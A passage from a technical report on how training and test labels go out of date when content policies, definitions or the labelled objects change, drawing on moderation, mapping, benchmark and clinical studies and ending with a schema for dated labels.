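Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it relabelled its old training posts or retrained its classifiers for the new policy. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 describes other steps. Meta audited its automated systems, found those that made too many mistakes, and switched them off while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers more signals. It also raised the confidence threshold its systems must meet to remove a post, and in some cases required several layers of review.

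A higher removal threshold helps with uncertain cases, but not necessarily with expired labels. Suppose a classifier trained on 2024 labels gives an ambiguous joke a 75% chance of being a violation, and a post calling gay people mentally ill a 97% chance. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% keeps the joke up. The other post still comes down, although the new policy allows it, because training on the old labels led the classifier to give such posts high scores.

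Meta's other changes may have limited this problem. The company said it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations. If it also switched off the classifiers that enforced the deleted bans, the old labels they were trained on would no longer affect users. The report doesn't name the systems that Meta switched off.

The Oversight Board had asked Meta to explain how its classifiers predict violations and how it sets their thresholds. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2024, Meta marked that recommendation as complete. The recommendation did not cover how the company updates training labels after a policy change.

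#### Counting violations under two definitions

The published figures can't show whether Meta's classifiers adapted. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from 7.4 million a year earlier. Over the same period, its actions against bullying and harassment fell 35%, from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. The larger fall for hateful conduct fits a looser rule, but the higher thresholds and greater reliance on user reports started at the same time, and the figures don't separate their effects.

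Meta also reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Classifiers that kept removing newly allowed posts would have added to those mistakes, so if Meta had any, other improvements must have outweighed their errors. The figure covers all of Meta's policies, so one of them could still have had a problem.

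A third measure is prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content users see that breaks its rules. Meta said prevalence was largely unchanged for most kinds of violation. The digital rights organisation SMEX replied that the January changes affect how Meta assesses and reports violations such as hate speech, so the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Under the old definition, 10 of every 10,000 views go to hate speech, and 3 of those 10 go to posts that the new policy allows. If users keep posting the same things, prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.07% on the day the policy changes. If the company instead reports a steady 0.10% and the mix of posts is the same, views of posts that were hate speech under the old definition have risen by about 43%. To compare the two periods fairly, someone would have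 to label a sample of posts from both under the same edition of the policy. That would also help to settle public disputes about the revision, such as the one in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

Reported prevalence can also change because reviewers label differently under the same written rule. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram as 0.06–0.07% in one quarter and 0.09–0.11% in the next. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which affected how they labelled the samples. If the training made reviewers apply the rule more accurately, some of the earlier labels were wrong when assigned.

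### The Xiaohongshu experiment

*Case as Judge* reports a rare measurement of how a policy change affects moderation systems. The paper comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform known in English as RedNote, and tests the company's own system, CaseLaw, on posts from its platform, so the company has an interest in the result.

The researchers collected 50,000 public posts that touch on hostility between men and women. Twenty moderators gave each post one of four labels: safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk. In each of five rounds, the team had a random 10% of the labels checked blind and sent the work back unless agreement exceeded 95%. They used 40,000 posts for training, 5,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for testing.

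The policy change was a simulation. Company experts wrote four exemptions that lower the risk level of some posts:

- posts about painful but not hostile feelings, such as missing a former partner
- posts with constructive advice on relations between men and women
- posts that only explain the law or how to avoid risks, without linking it to real events or controversies
- factual posts about one individual that don't generalise to a whole sex

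The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%, while the posts stayed the same. All of the exemptions loosened the policy, as did the Meta changes listed in the table.

#### How CaseLaw works

CaseLaw decides on a new post by comparing it with past decisions. A language model writes a structured summary that keeps six to eight suspicious passages word for word and adds the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that similar posts get similar lists. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in its library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and a case that passes its threshold counts as one vote for its current label. If no case passes, the post goes to a human.

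Suppose nine cases pass, five labeled "medium risk" and four labeled "safe". CaseLaw labels the post "medium risk". After the policy change, moderators decide that an exemption covers two of the five and relabel them "safe". The vote is now six to three for "safe", although neither model has changed.

#### Results before and after the change

The researchers compared CaseLaw with five other methods. The table gives precision and recall, in per cent, averaged over the four risk levels.

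| Method | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the policy as text | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
| Language model given similar past cases with their old labels | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta | 58.8 / 58.8 | 50.3 / 50.1 |
| Fine-tuned model, which continued its training on the labelled posts | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
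| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also looks up past cases | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| CaseLaw, with updated labels | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

The fine-tuned model lost 12 points of precision and 11 of recall, while CaseLaw lost less than 2 of each. The interpretation of this gap depends on whether the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on the new labels, which the paper does not state.

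The size of the fall suggests that the models kept giving much the same answers after the policy changed. Suppose a model labels 77% of the test posts correctly under the old policy, and then gives exactly the same answers after 20% of the labels change. It is still right on 77% of the posts whose labels stayed the same, which makes up about 62% of the whole test. It may also gain a few points from posts that it used to get wrong and whose new labels happen to match its answers. The total should be between about 62% and 66%, and the reported averages are 65.1 and 65.6. This is only a rough check, because average precision and recall are not quite the same as accuracy, and the test posts may not have the same share of changed labels as the whole collection.

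If the fine-tuned model was not retrained, the experiment mainly compares a system with current labels against one with expired labels. The model lost about 12 points after a rule change that affected a fifth of the posts, which is good evidence that expired labels hurt performance but weak evidence that looking up cases works better than retraining. A fairer test would fine-tune the model again on the same corrected labels that CaseLaw received.

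The result for Class-RAG is also hard to interpret. Its performance fell even more than the plain fine-tuned model's. The paper describes the case library as editable but doesn't say whether the researchers updated it. Either the library kept the old labels, or the model's training under the old policy outweighed the new ones.

CaseLaw avoids retraining but still requires relabelling. If the library has the same share of changed labels as the full collection, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases needed new labels. In the experiment, the moderators had already marked every post that an exemption covered. On a live platform, they would have to find affected cases with keyword searches and by looking for cases similar to a few examples. *Case as Judge* recommends these searches but doesn't report how many affected cases they find. Any case the moderators miss keeps voting with its old label.

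A large revision can also unbalance the library. In a separate test, when the most common label was made eight times as common as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%, because the common label tended to win the votes. Exemptions that move thousands of cases to lower risk levels shift the library toward this kind of imbalance. This may be why CaseLaw's recall for high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8% after the policy change, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

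### When the words change and the rule stays the same

A platform's labels can also become a poor guide to new posts when people start to use a word differently. Suppose a policy bans insults against a group, and members of the group adopt one of the insults as a name for themselves. The policy hasn't changed, but many new posts that use the word are not insulting.

In the notation y = f(x, t, v), a rule change alters v, while a change in language alters t. An old post may need a new label after a rule change, but not after a change in language. A post that used a word as an insult is still an insult after the word's meaning changes, so its label is still correct. The error comes from applying that label to a new post with the same wording. Relabeling old posts using the word's current meaning would add mistakes.

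Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, show how hard it is to judge a word from the text alone. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether eight language models could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses in 300 social media posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, and at least five annotators from the relevant community had judged it.

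Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the three slurs together, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every score was below zero. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions of the two uses.

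Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the test was set up. The annotators judged the posts as if the author belonged to the group, which a platform often can't know. WildGuard, one of the models, classified every reclaimed post as harmful, but it was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may do better. The study compares speakers and contexts, not years, so it doesn't measure how fast such labels go out of date. It does show that a timestamp alone isn't enough to label these posts correctly, because the same words can be an insult from one person and a friendly greeting from another on the same day.

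In one test, which resembles a rule change, Chance and Chang added a sentence to the written policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in the probabilities it assigns, rather than a better ability to tell the two uses apart, and warn that the model may now miss more real abuse.

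### Giving the policy to a language model as text

ShieldGemma can respond to a new sentence in the policy because its input includes the policy each time it classifies a post. Developers can do the same with a general-purpose language model by putting both the policy and the post into the prompt, the text the model receives. The model then outputs "allowed" or "violation". After a policy change, developers edit the prompt instead of collecting new labels and training a new classifier.

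The main argument for this method is speed, because the model can in principle apply the new edition to the next post. The developers can also save the prompt, so they know which edition the model is using.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on 4,000 Bluesky posts that they had labelled themselves, including the random sample of 1,000. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to the short category definitions in the prompt raised F1 scores by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. On the random sample, Google's Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1 score, 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system.

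A score of 0.60 still means many mistakes. Of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample, Gemini 3.5 found about 18, and it also flagged about 15 safe posts. Bluesky's system found about 3 and flagged no safe ones. With so few unsafe posts, a few different judgements would change the scores noticeably. Bluesky keeps its human moderators' rules private, so the researchers used the published rules of Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. The models may therefore have followed a somewhat different policy from the platform's.

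When the researchers asked two of the models to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, about 40% of the 177 rules never appeared in either model's answers. Many of these rules may not have applied to those posts. But a company that edits one of them can't assume the model will follow the change and would have to test the model on posts that the rule covers.

Fine-tuning for safety can make a model less responsive to new instructions. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, while the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full Bluesky policy didn't close the gap.

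Majumdar and colleagues also gave the models past decisions as examples instead of written rules. With the examples, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59, almost the same as with the rules, but cost about three times as much to run. Past decisions are labels, so somebody would have to correct them after a rule change, as in the CaseLaw library.

#### Limits of the method

The Xiaohongshu study gives the least encouraging result for policy prompts. A language model that received the policy as text scored about 50% under the old policy and 46% under the new one. Its score fell less than the fine-tuned model's but was much lower under both policies. The fine-tuned model still scored about 65% under the new policy, so a model trained on expired labels was more accurate than one that had the current policy but hadn't been fine-tuned. This comparison used only one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The study used stronger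 models, including GPT-6.1-sol, to write summaries, but didn't report how well they apply the policy directly.

Small changes in a prompt's formatting can also alter a model's decisions. *Policy-as-Prompt* cites experiments in which language models gave different results when the same instructions appeared as bullet points instead of paragraphs, or with different capitalization and spacing. A team that stores a model's answers as labels would therefore need to record the exact prompt and the model, as well as the edition of the policy.

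Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave. The company that develops a model usually sets instructions that take priority over a platform's policy. Users can also write posts that trick the model into ignoring the policy. And because the model learned from older text, it may misread words whose meaning has since changed. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

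Policy prompts also don't remove the need for current labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* explains that developers often check whether a prompt conveys the policy correctly by comparing the model's decisions with those of human labellers. Suppose a company tests models on 1,000 posts labelled before a revision that changes the correct label for 100 of them. A model that applies the new policy perfectly scores 90%, while one that ignores the revision and applies the old policy perfectly scores 100%, so the company would choose the wrong model.

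This matters more as platforms hand moderation to language models. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that Meta aimed to move more than 90% of its review work for some kinds of content to AI by the end of the year. In November, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Meta employees had told the Guardian in interviews that the new systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. In its statement, Meta didn't say which version of the policy the test labels followed.

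## Why a model trained on expired labels can be confidently wrong

Outdated test labels can lead a company to choose the wrong model, but outdated training labels cause problems earlier, because the model learns the old answer from them. The more of those labels agree, the more confident the model is in that answer, whether or not they are still correct.

### How label counts become confidence

Suppose a platform used to ban posts that resell concert tickets and now allows them. Its training set holds 1,000 such posts. Moderators labelled 900 of them "violation" before the change and 100 "allowed" after it. A classifier trained on all 1,000 gives every post the same probability, p, of being a violation because the posts look so alike.

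Training usually minimises log loss, which charges each example the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label. A post labelled "violation" costs −ln p, and a post labelled "allowed" costs −ln(1 − p). The average over the 1,000 posts is

L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p).

The average is lowest where its slope is zero:

−0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.9.

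If 90% of the posts that a classifier can't tell apart carry a label, giving that label a probability of 50% produces an average log loss of 0.69 per post, 90% produces 0.33, and 99% produces 0.47, so training settles at 90%. In any mixture, the best probability for a label is its share among the examples that the classifier can't tell apart.

The classifier therefore calls every ticket post a violation, with 90% confidence. Under the current policy, its accuracy on these posts is zero.

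New labels are slow to change the classifier's decisions. If moderators label another 50 ticket posts a month, it takes 16 months for the "allowed" labels to equal the 900 old ones in number. After eight months the classifier's confidence has fallen to 64%, but it still flags every ticket post. The team can shorten the wait by relabelling the old posts or giving them less weight in training.

Real classifiers can differ from this calculation. If the newer posts mention this year's tours, a classifier may learn that ticket posts with recent names are allowed. It would then label many new posts correctly using a clue unrelated to the policy. A large model trained for too long can also memorise individual labels and output nearly 100% confidence where the labels are mixed.

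### The same counts from random mistakes

If the platform had kept its ban on ticket posts but moderators had carelessly marked 100 of the 1,000 "allowed", the training set and the classifier would be the same.

| | 100 careless mistakes | 900 expired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the training set | 900 "violation", 100 "allowed" | 900 "violation", 100 "allowed" |
| Classifier's answer | "Violation", 90% confidence | "Violation", 90% confidence |
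| Correct answer today | "Violation" | "Allowed" |
| Accuracy on these posts | 100% | 0% |

The classifier is underconfident if the labels contain careless mistakes, since it reports 90% and is always right, but it is badly overconfident if the labels have expired. The label counts can't distinguish these two cases, though the dates of the labels could.

This makes it dangerous to clean data by the common method of deleting every example whose label contradicts a confident prediction. That method removes the 100 wrong labels when they are careless mistakes, but after a policy change it removes the 100 correct labels, and the retrained classifier is almost certain of the old answer.

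Random mistakes are even less harmful when there are many categories, because they spread out. With ten categories, the right label can be the most common one with only 40% of the total if the other 60% is spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. Expired labels rarely spread out this way, since examples of the same kind usually carry the same old label.

Mistakes in training labels averaged out in one satellite mapping study, *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*. A classifier trained on the US Cropland Data Layer agreed with independent human judgements better than the layer itself did. The human interpreters judged 69.3% of the places that the layer marked as cultivated to be cultivated, compared with 86% of those that the classifier marked. The paper explains that a pixel with an isolated wrong label still looks like its true category, and the classifier follows the pattern across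 8.6 million pixels. It adds that the classifier would learn any mistake that the layer made consistently for a whole type of land, and that the study's data can't distinguish isolated mistakes from consistent ones.

Map errors often follow a pattern. In the National Land Cover Database labels that Saif and colleagues tested, the most common confusion was between low vegetation and impervious surfaces such as roofs and roads. Building on a field would cause this confusion, but so would a 30-metre cell that covers both a house and its lawn. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the labels had expired.

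### New houses on an old map

When objects change after they are labeled, the outdated labels can resemble random mistakes or the effects of a policy change, depending on what the classifier can see. Suppose a mapping agency pairs new images with an old map. Its training set has 20,000 tiles that show houses, including 1,000 that show recently built ones. Of these, 700 still have the label "farmland" from the old map. The other 300 have the label "built-up land" because the map-makers had already recorded the construction.

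If the images are too blurred to distinguish new houses from old ones, all 20,000 tiles look alike. Only 3.5% of them are labeled "farmland", so the expired labels act like noise, and the classifier predicts "built-up land" with 96.5% confidence, which is correct even for the new estates.

If the images are sharp enough to show bare gardens, young trees and fresh asphalt, the classifier can tell new housing estates from older ones. Since 70% of the new estates are labelled "farmland", it wrongly classifies every new estate as farmland with 70% confidence. Sharper images or a more capable model can therefore make the result worse, because they let the classifier reproduce the old map's errors more closely.

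A model is more likely to be confidently wrong when labels expire together, as they tend to in places such as the edges of towns. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011), an early work on finding wrong labels, lists land-cover change among the causes of mislabeling and mentions regions of rapid economic development.

A rule change gives less protection, because it can change the correct label for every example of a kind at once. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, simulated this with four collections: mobile-money payments, census records, network traffic and research papers. Each record was labeled by a written rule, which Lamaakal then revised, for instance by lowering a threshold. If the threshold for a suspicious payment drops from 5,000 units to 3,000, only payments between those amounts need new labels. On average, the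 revisions changed the labels of 10.8% of the stored records.

A model that was not updated scored 82.7% under the new rules, while one retrained on fully corrected labels scored 92.8%. The 10.1-point gap is close to the share of changed labels, as the derivation predicts. A model that is right on 92.8% of the unaffected records and wrong on all the affected ones would score about 82.8%, which suggests that the old model got almost none of the affected records right. This check is rough, because the figures are averages over several datasets and kinds of revision, and the share of changed labels may differ in the test data. Lamaakal did not measure the old model's confidence in its answers on the affected records.

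### Why the usual test misses the error

Suppose the ticket posts are part of a training collection of 10,000 posts. The engineers set aside a random 2,000 for testing, including 200 ticket posts, of which 180 are labelled "violation" and 20 "allowed". The classifier calls all 200 violations with 90% confidence, and 180 of these predictions match the labels. Its measured accuracy on these posts is therefore also 90%, which is perfect calibration.

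Suppose the classifier is also right on 1,710 of the other 1,800 posts, at 95% confidence. Its measured accuracy is 1,890 out of 2,000, or 94.5%. Under the current policy it is 1,710 out of 2,000, or 85.5%. A bigger test set or repeated random splits wouldn't reveal this gap, because every random sample has about the same proportion of expired labels.

Even with correct test labels, a single calibration score can hide the problem. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by predicted probability and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual rate in each group, weighted by group size. With corrected labels, the ticket posts have a gap of 90 points, but they make up a tenth of the test, so they add only 9 points to the average. Someone who sees an ECE of 0.09 could easily conclude that the classifier is slightly overconfident about everything.

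### Splitting by date

A split by date trains the model on older examples and tests it on newer ones, as in deployment. Random splits generally give better scores. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) compares the two kinds of split for language models trained to assign topics to laws and biomedical articles. It reports micro-F1, an F1 score calculated over all the labels together.

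| Collection | Random split | Split by date |
|---|---|---|
| UK laws, 18 topics | 89.3 | 80.4 |
| EU laws, 20 topics | 86.8 | 79.3 |
| Biomedical articles, 16 topics | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Biomedical articles, 112 topics | 71.9 | 68.6 |

The UK test is demanding because its training laws date from 1975 to 2002 and its test laws from 2008 to 2018. Chalkidis and Søgaard also wanted to include US hospital records labelled with ICD-9 codes, but the dates in that collection had been altered to protect patients. Anonymising records can destroy the information needed to split them by date.

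The gap is not always large. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) searched 1,853 public datasets for time columns and found only 14 outside finance with genuine timestamps. On these, random splits scored 0.023 higher in AUC on average, and they scored higher on just over half of the datasets. There was almost no gap on the 92 foreign-exchange datasets the study used as a control.

Calibration can look better under a random split too. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied models that predict clicks on online advertisements, using 40.4 million advertisement displays from ten days in October 2014. For logistic regression, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0051 on a random split and 0.0092 on the day after the training period. Across three training runs, the random-split ECE was between 55% and 62% of the next-day ECE. This ratio was less consistent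 for two neural networks, and no model's error grew steadily with the number of days since training.

None of these gaps measures expired labels. Liu's labels can't expire, because a recorded click remains a click, and the models lose calibration because the people and advertisements change from day to day. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) show in *Building for Tomorrow* how much can change while labelling stays the same. They chose three text collections, covering 6 to 19 years, that had been labelled uniformly throughout, and balanced the labels in each year. They trained a model on each year and tested it on every other year. Performance fell as the training and test years grew further apart, and it fell less for book reviews than for social media posts, where language changes faster.

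A split by date reveals expired labels only if the test labels follow the new rule. In the ticket example, the outcome depends on who labelled the test posts, and when:

| Test set | Policy behind most of its labels | Ticket posts flagged as violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole collection | Old | Mostly counted as right |
| Newer posts, labelled before the change | Old | Counted as right |
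| Newer posts, labelled after the change | New | Counted as wrong |
| Old posts, relabelled after the change | New | Counted as wrong |

Newer inputs are therefore not enough if their labels come from an old map or an old policy.

Pinterest uses the approach in the last row. According to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), the company's experts relabel a trusted set of posts under the revised policy and keep both labels for each post. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many posts moved from each category to each of the others. The company then scores its human reviewers and language models against the new labels only.

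Monitoring a model after release needs current labels for the same reason. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) tested a chart that accumulates evidence of miscalibration and raises an alarm when there is enough. In a simulation, a neural network had to recognise vehicles in a stream of images. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images, none of which showed anything that flies, but did so after new subtypes appeared and the network lost its calibration. Such a chart compares predictions with labels as they arrive, so it would raise no alarm if moderators kept applying the old ticket policy.

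### Outdated answers in tests of language models

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often outdated reference answers cause correct answers to be marked wrong. It covers five sets of factual questions used to test language models, in which each question's reference answer serves as its label. One set gives China as the most populous country, which was right until India overtook it.

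A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. For each one, a program searched Wikipedia and the wider web in July 2025, and a language model extracted the current answer. Human reviewers judged 89.52% of 105 sampled answers accurate. Eight language models released in 2023 and 2024 then answered the same questions, and another model judged whether the answers matched.

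The table gives two results, both as shares of the time-sensitive questions. A reference answer is outdated if it differs from the retrieved answer. A mark is misleading if a model's answer is marked wrong for not matching the reference, even though it matches the retrieved answer.

| Question set | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated reference answers | Misleading marks, lowest to highest model |
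|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

The effect on a total score is smaller, because most of the questions aren't time-sensitive. GPT-4o mini received misleading marks on 23.1% of the time-sensitive questions in TruthfulQA, or about 4.5% of the whole set. On TriviaQA, the figures were 19.9% and 0.4%. A few points can still change the ranking of two closely matched models, and models with current knowledge lose the most.

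The figure of 63.8% outdated reference answers for BoolQ is probably too high. GPT-4o mini's answer matched the retrieved answer on 77.8% of those questions, and the reference answer differed from both on 17.1%. All three answers therefore agreed on 60.7%, which can't happen if only 36.2% of the reference answers were current. Perhaps 63.8% is the share still current. In the other datasets, between 24% and 37% of the time-sensitive reference answers were outdated, though some of those may be retrieval mistakes.

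An outdated passage supplied with a question can also pull a model towards the old answer. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, which may be out of date. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, matched the current answer more often than the reference answer, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, it matched the reference answer more often, by 12.2 points. Scoring against the reference answers can therefore reward a model for repeating an outdated passage.

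### New instructions against earlier training

A language model given a new policy in its prompt may still follow what it learned earlier. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei of eBay, 2026) measured how often models follow the new policy, testing two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on medical misinformation and hate speech.

Each model first judged 500 examples per subject without any policy, answering only "remove" or "allow". It then judged them again with a more permissive policy in its prompt, and again with a more restrictive one. Barreto and colleagues looked at the cases where the first answer conflicted with the direction of the policy, which were the examples the model had first removed for the permissive policy and those it had first allowed for the restrictive one.

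| Subject and model | Permissive policy: decisions changed | Confidence in the rest | Restrictive policy: decisions changed | Confidence in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama | 69.4% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 82.8% |
| Medical, Mistral | 80.0% | 41.1% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Hate speech, Llama | 50.9% | 80.4% | 48.0% | 87.6% |
| Hate speech, Mistral | 73.4% | 63.4% | 58.1% | 94.7% |

The new policy changed between 10.2% and 80.0% of the conflicting decisions. In the paper's table, the model's mean confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the answer it kept, ranged from 41.1% to 94.7%. The paper's text gives a narrower range, 60.9% to 94.7%.

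The study overstates the resistance, because some of the kept decisions were correct under the new policy. The two groups of cases add up to all 500 examples for each model and subject, so the restrictive policy's "conflicts" include harmless posts that it also allows. Mistral's 94.7% is the clearest example. The model kept 36 decisions there, and by the paper's breakdown about 35 of them involved posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. According to the dataset's labels, the restrictive policy should allow those posts, so the model was confident and correct in keeping those decisions.

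The same problem affects the paper's surprising fine-tuning result. When Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,500 examples labelled under the restrictive hate speech policy, the share of changed decisions fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. Most of the unchanged decisions were again about harmless posts, which the model had been trained to allow.

Some of the resistance is real. Llama had allowed many false health claims, and the restrictive policy required it to remove any claim without clear medical support. It changed its decision on only 17.2% of the false claims and 16.1% of the partly true ones. A platform that put this policy in a prompt would have seen little effect on the claims it most wanted to remove.

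These decisions come from the models' earlier training in general. Nobody has shown that any of the labels behind them had expired, and Barreto and colleagues couldn't examine the training data. Their results show that a model can keep an old answer with high confidence after receiving a new rule, but not why it learned that answer.

### Calibration after a definition changes

Few studies have directly measured calibration after a rule change, and the closest come from medicine. In 2010 an international group proposed lower blood sugar thresholds for diagnosing gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that develops during pregnancy. Many health organisations later adopted the thresholds, so some women whom doctors would previously have classed as healthy now counted as having the condition.

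*Performance of early risk assessment tools* (Kotzaeridi, Blätter and colleagues, 2021) tested 15 published models that predict the condition early in pregnancy on 1,132 women in Vienna, 21.1% of whom developed it under the newer criteria. Four of the models built on older criteria were developed in groups where 2.4% to 8.7% of women had the condition. Most of the models checked for calibration underestimated the risk. The models still ranked women by risk acceptably, with AUCs between 0.607 and 0.769.

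A model that underestimates a person's risk of a condition is too confident that the person will not have it. Suppose that, of 100 similar women, 6 would have the condition under the old criteria and 20 under the new ones. A model trained on the old labels gives each woman a 6% risk, so it is 94% confident that she will not have the condition. Under the new criteria, that prediction is right for only 80 of the 100 women.

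The change of definition can't explain the whole gap in Vienna, because the women there also differed from those in the original studies. The hospital may have treated more high-risk women. Separating the two causes would require labelling the same women under both sets of criteria.

Kotzaeridi and colleagues then recalibrated the models by adjusting their probabilities to match observed rates. Six of the nine recalibrated models became acceptable or nearly perfect. Recalibration can work because lower diagnostic thresholds mostly add women who already looked more at risk than average, so the models' original ranking of women by risk remains useful.

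Recalibration wouldn't help the filter tell the ticket posts from real violations. Suppose the filter gives 90% to 200 ticket posts, which no longer break the rules, and to 200 posts selling counterfeit goods, 180 of which still do. With fresh labels, 180 of the 400 posts are violations, so recalibration lowers the probability for all of them to 45%. The filter is now calibrated at that level, but it allows all 400 posts, including the 180 violations. Recalibration only adjusts scores, so it can't separate posts that started with the same score. The filter needs new training labels to learn the difference.

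The effect is smaller for sepsis, which has several definitions in use at the same time. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a prediction model from Epic on Sepsis-3 labels from their own hospitals, then tested it on 198,494 later hospital visits under three definitions.

| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUC | ECE |
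|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in training | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1, used for reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, used for public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The model's calibration was slightly worse under the sepsis definitions it wasn't trained on. Its scores were poor probabilities even under the training definition, because an expected calibration error of 0.05 is larger than the share of visits with sepsis. Its AUC was highest under SEP-1, a definition not used in training, so a good AUC doesn't show that a model's labels follow the definition in use.

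Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) come closest to following labels over time in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They trained models on data from earlier years at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, up to 2021. AUCs stayed stable for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury. Calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals, though only slightly at one, and for delirium at one hospital. It did not shift for acute kidney injury.

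Cabanillas Silva and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arose because the labels came from different sources. Sepsis and delirium labels came from the ICD codes assigned at discharge, and coders' habits and policies can change. Kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule applied to laboratory results. Kidney injury was also far more common, so they reduced its sample size and frequency to see whether a shift would appear. None did, which makes the labelling explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

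Lamaakal's benchmark allows a cleaner test because it labels the same records under both the old rule and the new one. Its models' confidence on the 10.8% of records whose labels changed would directly measure how sure a model is of an expired answer.

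## Ground truth that carries dates

To correct old labels, a team first has to find them. A moderator's "violation" label on a post reselling concert tickets doesn't show whether it was assigned before or after the policy changed. A team can solve this by storing a few more facts with each label when someone assigns it. Hospitals, map-makers and archivists already store some of these facts, though rarely all of them.

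### The fields of a dated label

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The category | Cropland |
| Observation date | When someone saw the thing, or took the photograph of it | 12 June 2018 |
| Recording time | When someone wrote the label down | 3 July 2018 |
| Scheme version | The edition of the code book or policy | Edition 1 |
| Start of the valid period | The first day on which the label is known to be correct | 12 June 2018 |
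| End of the valid period | The last such day, or "open" | Open |

In this table, each row's valid period covers the days on which its label is correct under that row's edition. The dates each edition was in force can go in a separate list, because they are the same for every label that follows that edition. To find the right label for a given day and edition, a program looks for a row with that edition whose valid period includes that day.

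Suppose the example is a grassy plot where apple trees cover 40% of the ground, and edition 1 counts a plot as cropland if crops cover at least 30%. The surveyor's notes mention the trees and the 40%. The plot could then have any of three separate histories:

- **Object change:** a developer clears the trees and starts building houses on 4 March 2021. A surveyor finds the houses in 2024 and gets the starting date from the building permit.
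- **Scheme change:** edition 2 takes effect in January 2022 and splits cropland into arable land and orchard.
- **Rule change:** edition 2 keeps the category "cropland" but raises the threshold to 50%.

In each case the agency adds a new row:

| Field | Original row | New row: object change | New row: scheme change | New row: rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
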